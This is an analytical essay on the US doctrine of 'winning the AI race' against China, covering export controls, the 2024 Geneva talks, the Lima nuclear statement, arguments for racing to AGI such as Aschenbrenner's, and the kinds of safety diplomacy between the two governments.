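# "Winning the AI race" as US strategic doctrine, and how it views safety talks with China

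## What the AI race is said to be, and what safety diplomacy involves

Since about 2021, much of US policy on artificial intelligence has rested on the view that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one side will win, and that any policy should be judged by whether it helps the United States win. This view, the race doctrine, has outlasted a change of president and of governing party. It also affects how Washington regards safety diplomacy, which covers talks between governments about the risks of AI, from exchanges of views to negotiations over verified limits on development. Many who hold the race doctrine favor the concession reading of such talks, which is that they harm the United States and benefit Beijing.

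The contest is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies need a great deal of compute, or processing power, to train and run these models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Chips are physical goods and few factories can make the best ones, so a government can try to keep them from a rival. The United States does this through export controls, which restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Analysts usually express the American lead, the gap between the best US and Chinese models, in months.

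Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many researchers expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The paper suggests it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs. Both matter to the race because AI that can do AI research might help build its own successors. A lead of a few months could then widen into a decisive strategic advantage, which is technological superiority great enough to dominate all rivals.

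"Super intelligence" (SI) recently acquired a second meaning. In US official documents since 29 September 2026, it has meant AI in general, including quite ordinary AI. President Trump signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). US agencies must now write "super intelligence", and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term days earlier, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

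### How the race idea reached Washington

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set three goals (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in "some technologies and applications" by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed for a first-mover advantage in it, for national defence as well as for the economy. It also acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, major original results in basic theory and enough first-rate researchers, and it called for AI that would be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

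The plan's translators disagreed about what mattered most in it, and its text supports both views. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot" because it was closer to a wish list than to a single clear objective, with some passages included only to placate ministries. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan as merely a bid for world domination, since Chinese officials were mainly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Elsa Kania, writing in the same brief, put more weight on rivalry and on the army's interest in AI, and judged that China might overtake the United States.

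In Washington, the rivalry got the most attention. The news site Axios covered the plan under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017). That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who then chaired a Pentagon advisory board, summarised the plan at a conference. He said in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) that the Chinese "will be better than us" by 2025 and would dominate the industry by 2030. His 2030 claim is a fair summary of the plan's language, but his 2025 claim goes well beyond the plan's goal, which covered only some technologies. Schmidt wanted a national effort like the one that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, with more money for research and easier immigration for scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat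 to U.S. Tech Leadership* made much the same demand and observed that China had already had its own Sputnik moment in 2016, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and the 15 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and must win the AI competition with China. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. They also described the competition as one of values, citing China's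 use of AI for surveillance and repression.

The main recommendations, in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, were expensive and specific:

- The armed forces should reach "military AI readiness" by 2025.
- The government should double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.
- The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and rebuild its own capacity to make them.
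- Washington and its allies should coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment.
- The vice president should lead a new Technology Competitiveness Council, and Congress should make it easier for skilled immigrants to come and stay.

Chips featured so prominently because, as Schmidt and Work pointed out, a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced ones.

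Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, links the commission to the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls through both ideas and people. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, was among the officials behind the controls. More broadly, the article argues that technology companies promoted the race because it served their interests. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Executives who stood to gain from federal AI spending did sit on the commission, which is a reason to check the commission's claims about China carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

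### What counts as winning

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version of the doctrine: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It doesn't specify what a country would have to do to win, and people who use the phrase mean at least four different things.

For some, winning means building AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both tied the prospects of democracy to democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. This is the only version of the race with a definite end point. It depends heavily on the first country to build AGI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because otherwise a lead of a few months would matter much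 less.

David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, measured victory by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack consists of US chips, cloud services, models and standards. A race for market share has no end date, and the lead can change from year to year.

For a third group, winning means military superiority. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy based on the principle that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month gap between models can vanish if the other side puts its AI to use in real operations faster. The fourth measure is economic growth. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts the sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries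 compete to use AI more widely. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers have a similar goal, since they want AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI.

A country can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, give the United States a narrow lead in the sprint to AGI. But China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is pioneering "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. If that continued, the United States would have the better models, China would get more out of AI in manufacturing, and each could claim to be winning.

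Policy also depends on how winning is measured. If an American company sells advanced chips to a Chinese one, the sale gives a rival computing power in a race to AGI, but it is a small win if the goal is for the world to run on American technology. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own. A mutual limit on building more powerful models would likewise be a major concession for a government trying to reach AGI first, and a smaller one for a government that measures success by market share or factory output.

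### Four levels of safety diplomacy

"Talks with China about AI risk" can mean anything from an afternoon's meeting to inspections of data centres, and what a government has to give up depends on which is meant.

The least demanding form is an exchange of views, in which officials explain which risks worry them and listen to the other side. They need time and an agreed position, and they may reveal some of their government's fears, but they commit it to nothing. In 2021, the NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* proposed a security dialogue of this kind with China, modelled on an existing one with Russia, so that each side could learn where the other feared that a conventional conflict might escalate quickly. China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest. *U.S. and China agree to "super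 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. This is also an exchange of views, and its subject is the risks and benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

An incident channel is an agreed line by which two governments tell each other about serious AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at the same summit to set one up. Each government has to name an office that will answer, and the two must agree on what counts as an incident. The harder part comes after an accident, when officials must decide whether to tell a rival about something they might prefer to hide.

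Governments can also share safety techniques and practices, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep it under human control. Kahl and Mitre, who want the United States to win, recommend starting with information about incidents and best practices for safety and control. But a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, including to an army. Someone has to decide what is safe to share, and companies hold much of the knowledge.

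The most demanding form of safety diplomacy is mutual limits with verification, in which each government gives up something it could otherwise build or do and lets the other check. In 2021 the NSCAI considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons "technically unverifiable" for the time being, and thought binding limits would probably have to wait for better verification methods. It therefore asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for ways to show another country that a weapon works as intended without revealing how it operates. Rendall and colleagues identify a more general obstacle, which is that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

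Some limits may be worth having without verification. The commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same, although nobody could check such promises. The situation they described is closer to an assurance problem, in which each side takes the risk mainly because it expects the other to. A government that trusts its rivals not to automate nuclear command then has less reason to automate its own. The commissioners called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a strict one each side does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check would be worth little. The argument for unverified limits is strongest where neither side much wants the forbidden thing for its own sake. It applies poorly to frontier AI, which both countries want for many reasons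 besides fear of each other.

The commissioners who told Congress that America had to win also asked it to open talks with China and to fund research on verification. They evidently did not regard talking as a concession. But the talks they proposed were about weapons and nuclear command, and would have placed no limit on the civilian models at the centre of the current debate. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

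### Timeline, 2017 to November 2026

- **July 2017:** China's State Council releases its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- **August 2018:** Congress creates the NSCAI.
- **March 2021:** The NSCAI submits its final report.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
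- **November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls for a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan. Trump declares that America "is going to win" the race, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports.
- **January 2026:** Hegseth signs the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy.
- **May 2026:** The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are weighing official talks on AI.
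- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agree on a dialogue and an incident channel. Trump orders US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
- **November 2026:** The month by which the next exchange of the new dialogue was due, according to Stan.

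## The Biden administration: chip controls alongside talks in Geneva

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he said Washington had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Eric Schmidt had founded the group hosting the speech to carry on the work of the NSCAI. Sullivan's aim went further than the NSCAI's 2021 report, which asked for a lead of at least two generations.

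Staying two generations ahead of China and keeping the largest possible lead are aims that lead to different export rules. Under the first, the government can let companies sell China an older chip each time they bring out a newer one, so the limit rises with the technology. A government pursuing the second has reason to keep the limit fixed while its companies improve their chips, so that the gap grows every year. No lead is big enough to satisfy the second aim, so an official who takes it literally will see some drawback in nearly anything that helps China or slows the United States.

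Sullivan's stated reasons in 2022 had little to do with AGI. He listed AI as one of several computing technologies, along with microelectronics and quantum systems, and said biotechnology and clean energy were equally important to national security. He also argued that export controls could hurt an adversary as well as deny it a technology. His example was that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

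Transformer traces the strategy partly to the belief that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. That belief probably explains the later tightening of the chip controls better than the original decision to impose them. According to the same article, the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The controls came earlier, as Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed out in an interview with The Cipher Brief (2024).

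### The small yard

Sullivan gave the policy its best-known description at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023, when he said the United States was protecting its foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023). It would place strict controls on a few technologies and leave the rest of its trade with China open. Trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. The controls covered the most advanced chips and the technology for making them. The administration was also screening foreign investment more closely and preparing limits on American investment abroad. Sullivan rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", saying the controls applied only to a narrow range of technology that could tilt the military balance, and only to a few countries that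 meant to challenge the United States militarily.

This speech is compatible with the one from 2022, because a government can restrict very few things and still want the largest possible lead in them. But restricting even a short list of chips can have very wide effects. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* observes that the controls could hold back Chinese work in every field that relies on heavy computation, including medicine and climate modelling as well as weapons.

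### How the fence grew

The Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, six months before Sullivan spoke at Brookings. They required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips working together. The rules also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips in China, and barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make such chips unless they had a licence. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower data link, which it could legally sell to Chinese customers.

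The department closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-link test, so that processing power alone could put a chip on the list, and added a test of processing power relative to chip size, to stop companies getting around the limit by selling many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls. The processing-power thresholds stayed fixed as American chips improved, which is consistent with Sullivan's 2022 aim.

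Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Sullivan presented it at the National Defense University in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), calling it the country's first strategy for using AI and managing its risks in national security. He said American companies had given the country a real lead, but that the lead was not guaranteed. The memorandum made foreign threats to the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority, called for faster visas for AI specialists, and required agencies to secure chip supply chains and put new models to use soon after their release. Sullivan warned that a country with the best models could still lose if its competitors deployed theirs sooner.

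Sullivan also argued that safety rules would help the United States move faster. Early railways could run trains faster once they had safety standards, and in his view agencies would likewise adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. He did not extend this argument to joint safety work with China. On China he said only that the United States should always be willing to talk about AI, to understand the risks better and correct misperceptions, and that talking did not lessen American concern about how Beijing used the technology.

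The largest addition was the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department released on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. ("We must stay in the lead," Biden said in a speech that Khalid (2025) covered for NPR the same day.) The rule divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, among them Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal.
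- All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exemptions for small orders and for companies that met security standards.

The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. The October 2022 rules did not cover weights, although Transformer lists them among those rules' targets. The 2025 control covered only the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private.

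After that, it was hard to describe the controls as a "small yard". Sullivan had said in 2023 that they did not target emerging economies, but less than two years later most of those economies had a quota. The administration's reason was that chips sold to a third country can be resold to China or rented to Chinese companies over the internet. In October, Sullivan had presented the plan as a way to give other countries plenty of computing power just behind the frontier, but a government that received a quota when its neighbour did not was unlikely to see it that way.

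The diffusion rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Sullivan had expected Trump to keep the older controls on China, which in his account Trump's first administration had started and Biden's had "built out into a full strategy". He said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that he was surprised when Trump moved to loosen the controls on chip sales.

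### Woodside and the road to Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has only one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders agree that the risks of advanced AI need attention and that their governments should hold talks to make it safer. Later in the readout, Biden commits to keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against US national security.

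According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions were a move to contain China and deprived its people of their right to development, and he asked the United States to lift its unilateral sanctions. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI but did not agree on their purpose. The Chinese text lists AI as one of several subjects for cooperation, along with counternarcotics, science and technology, while the American sentence covers only risk and safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement on AI modest and the Chinese wording vaguer than the American.

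Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in April 2024 to hold the first formal meeting on AI. Before the delegations flew out, senior American officials told reporters that they did not expect any "particular deliverables", only an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI, and said that American technology protection policies, chiefly the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation".

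One of the officials said the meeting was worthwhile because the United States had long dealt with competitors on global safety, and because communication about critical AI risks could make the world safer even though the two governments disagreed about many uses of AI. The case for talking was also partly competitive. The same official described a competition "to shape the rules of the road", in which Washington would put forward its own approach to AI safety and look for rules that every country could accept.

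### Who met in Geneva, and what they raised

The talks took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. According to Transformer, Chhabra was among the people who did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. The Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the controls, also sent officials. The Chinese delegates were therefore talking to people who knew the controls well and whose government had already refused to bargain over them.

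Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese account. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. China had put a diplomat in charge, whereas both American leaders were technology officials. This fits with a Chinese view of the meeting as one part of the wider relationship, in which export controls were a natural subject.

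Neither government published a transcript, so the evidence for what happened comes from two short official summaries. Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, called the discussion "candid and constructive". She said the Americans had argued that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to enjoy its benefits, and had raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC", but she gave no examples. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that, before the talks, an official had told reporters that China was deploying AI rapidly in civilian, military and security settings, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

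The Chinese delegates wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, and they protested against American restrictions. Geopolitechs translates their phrase as "restrictions and pressure", while the Chinese government's English text, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "restrictions and repression". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, noted that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Each side used the meeting partly to object to something the other had no intention of changing. They agreed that AI brings both risks and opportunities, and that they would carry out what their presidents had decided at Woodside.

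### Why there was no second round

In *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, is quoted as saying that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, which they did not. Sullivan discussed AI safety with Xi in Beijing in late August 2024, but the trip produced no specific result on AI, according to Camp and Bachman (2025) in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts two years without any official dialogue on AI before Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one.

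The reason the talks stopped is not known for certain. The simplest explanation is that each government had already got what it could from them. American officials had told China their concerns and had refused to discuss the chip controls. China had protested against the controls and could expect the same answer at a second meeting. The US election may also have mattered, since it was less than six months away and Chinese negotiators had little reason to invest effort in an outgoing administration. There is no sign that anyone in Washington stopped the talks because holding them had too many drawbacks.

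The two governments worked together on AI at the UN in the same year, so a general refusal by Beijing to deal with Washington on the subject is not a good explanation either. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and in July the United States backed a Chinese one on helping developing countries to use AI. Camp and Bachman report that China's UN ambassador publicly thanked the Americans for their part in it. Both resolutions were easy to support because they were non-binding, and they did not affect the chip controls.

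### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The most definite result came on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the election, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Sullivan told reporters in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement together.

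The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Camp and Bachman describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Armies could still use AI for early warning, for choosing targets or for advising the person who decides, and a leader who acts within minutes on a machine's mistaken warning has only formal control. The statement also includes no way to check compliance. Sullivan described a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and he called the statement a place to start.

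The Lima agreement required the United States to give up almost nothing. It had made the same commitment in 2022, in a document submitted with Britain and France, and its officials had been urging China and Russia to follow. China was the one that changed its position. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since China declined, only weeks earlier, to sign a document with similar language at a conference in Seoul. He replied that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. Of everything the Biden administration did with China on AI, this is the clearest counterexample to the view that such talks are a concession, since the United States obtained a promise it wanted from China by repeating its own. It is less clear how much the promise is worth. Nuclear arms talks had stalled by then, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance Trump would build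 on the agreement.

The controls came up in Lima as well. Xi alluded to "small yard, high fences" in his opening remarks, according to a reporter at Sullivan's briefing. Sullivan answered with his argument from Brookings that the restrictions covered a very small fraction of trade and were meant to keep high-end chips from being used against the United States and its allies. He said the administration would support the policy to the end of its term and recommend it to the next administration. The December 2024 restrictions followed sixteen days later. Neither the statement on nuclear weapons nor the talks in Geneva appears to have led the United States to ease or even delay the controls.

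### What officials said in private

In January 2025, as the administration was leaving office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that "every background conversation" about AI with Biden's senior team had come back to China. The officials did worry about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they said in private that every move aimed to keep China from winning in AI and, in the reporters' paraphrase, that nothing else mattered.

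This account should be treated with some caution, because the officials are anonymous and the harshest line is a summary by the reporters, who had an interest in a striking story. Taken literally, that line also goes too far. An administration that cared about nothing else would hardly have spent a year writing rules against bias in its own use of AI or asked Xi for a statement on nuclear weapons. The line is more convincing as evidence of priorities, because when officials had to choose between relations with Beijing and a tighter chip rule, they chose the rule in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

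Sullivan's on-the-record comments in the same article are harder to reduce to a simple race. With three days left in office, he warned that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. He said Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as governments had once done for nuclear weapons, and he saw no contradiction between cooperating with China and competing with it. At Brookings, he had already described keeping lines of communication open with a competitor as "strategic maturity".

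### How far the administration saw talks as a concession

The Biden administration did not regard an exchange of views with China as a concession. It agreed to the Geneva meeting, thought it useful, defended it in public and would apparently have held another. If it had seen the meeting as a concession, it would have asked for something in return for coming, and there is no indication that it did.

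The Biden administration was much more guarded about anything beyond conversation. It excluded technical collaboration in advance, which ruled out most sharing of safety techniques, including some that might have benefited both countries, such as methods for preventing accidental launches or losses of control. It set up no channel for communicating about incidents. The only commitment it sought from China concerned nuclear weapons, an area where it had already bound itself. These limits suggest that officials thought deeper safety diplomacy could reduce the US lead and designed the talks so that the question would not come up.

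There was a sound argument for keeping the talks separate from the chip controls. If discussing AI risk is good for both countries, neither should need concessions to attend, and a government that relaxes its controls to get a meeting teaches its rival to demand more concessions for the next one. But only the United States accepted this separation. Beijing saw the controls as the most important AI issue between the two countries, so talks that excluded them offered it little beyond a chance to complain.

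Neither government's account of Geneva or Lima mentions a proposal to limit frontier AI. The administration never had to say publicly whether it would have accepted such a limit if China had offered a verifiable one. Its commitment to the largest possible lead in chips suggests it would have been reluctant, but Sullivan's parting advice to Trump suggests at least one senior official would have wanted to discuss such an offer.

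## Essays and scenarios about a race to AGI, 2024–2025

The Biden administration defended its chip controls mainly by citing the military balance, and said little in public about what would happen if China built AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner took up that question in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He had worked at OpenAI on keeping superhuman AI under control until the company fired him, and he responded by founding an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He makes the fullest argument for racing, and the other texts of 2024 and 2025 mostly repeat parts of it or respond to it.

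### From trend lines to superintelligence

In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He attributed the improvement partly to training compute, which had been growing about threefold a year, and to better algorithms, which were adding roughly as much again. At those rates, "effective compute" would grow about 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner projected 100,000-fold growth, which requires one of the trends to speed up, and he thought planned spending on data centres might do that. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as giving models tools, which would turn chatbots into agents. He acknowledged one serious obstacle, that companies were running out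 of internet text to train on.

His next step was an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research. *From AGI to Superintelligence* assumes tens of millions of advanced chips, enough to generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, those chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would still leave the equivalent of about 100 million researchers working day and night.

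Aschenbrenner assumed that automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, enough to fit a decade of it into one year. He did not expect a millionfold speed-up, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. Progress would then keep accelerating if each tenfold improvement made the next one less than ten times harder to find, and he read the evidence as favouring acceleration. The objection he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading labs. If extra researchers without extra compute add so little now, millions of automated ones might add less than Aschenbrenner supposed.

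### How a lead would become dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of a race to AGI partly to Bostrom's early papers. According to the article, worries about advanced AI shifted in 2021 and 2022 from misuse in general to China in particular.

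In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, because superintelligence would speed up research in every military field at once and could compress a century of progress into less than a decade. Most technological leads are less decisive, since a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. He compared the possible advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough after a very fast intelligence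 explosion.

The obvious counterargument is that a country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate however advanced its enemy is. Aschenbrenner replied that superintelligence could probably remove even that ability. Better sensors might find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. This is the most speculative part of his case and also the most necessary, because otherwise the country in second place could still deter the winner. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

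Even a country that got superintelligence first would have to turn research into working weapons before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner allowed for "frictions" but thought that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country would have enough time. Chinese labs tend to trail American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost, so a lasting and decisive lead is unlikely for either side. This is good evidence about AI development so far but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which the same gap in months would mean a much larger gap in ability. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast automated research would go.

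### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly for safety. He expected that systems far smarter than people would be very hard to control, and that the United States might have to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or move much of its compute to safety research. It could do so and still stay ahead if its lead were two years rather than two months, which he described in Situational Awareness as being able to "cash in" parts of the lead.

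In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful", mainly for a reason that would apply to any two rivals. He argued that governments will take the risks of superintelligence seriously only once they believe it is coming, and by then they will also believe that a lead of a few months could decide which of them dominates the other. Each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do so. He contrasted this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A limit on AI would be more like an agreement to have almost no nuclear weapons, under which a small secret programme could overturn the balance of power.

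Cheating is only this tempting if it is fast and hard to detect. Aschenbrenner himself expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, which suggests that at least part of the cheating would be visible. A government could more easily hide better algorithms running on chips it already had. His objection applies only to mutual limits, not to an exchange of views or an incident channel, which would leave both countries free to keep building.

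Aschenbrenner wanted a deal with China once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". China would then have no better option than to accept. In *The Project*, he modelled the offer on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively. In return, other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value. A smaller group of democracies would develop the technology together, much as in the entente strategy that Dario Amodei proposed later that year.

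The plan is weakest when the offer is made. A rival that has just learned it will lose for good has every reason to attack before the lead becomes unbeatable, and Aschenbrenner admitted that the incentive to strike first would be "tremendous". He hoped the offer would prevent such an attack. But he also expected the winner to be able to destroy any rival's forces with few losses. Beijing would then have to trust the United States to keep its promise out of restraint alone, at the point when China was least able to respond to a betrayal.

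He expected the US government to run the effort by 2027 or 2028, through a joint venture with the labs or something like a defence contract. His main claim, he wrote, was that this would happen whether or not people wanted it. He thought officials would begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed "an AGI Manhattan Project".

### A Manhattan Project for AGI, and an "AI War"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for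 defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

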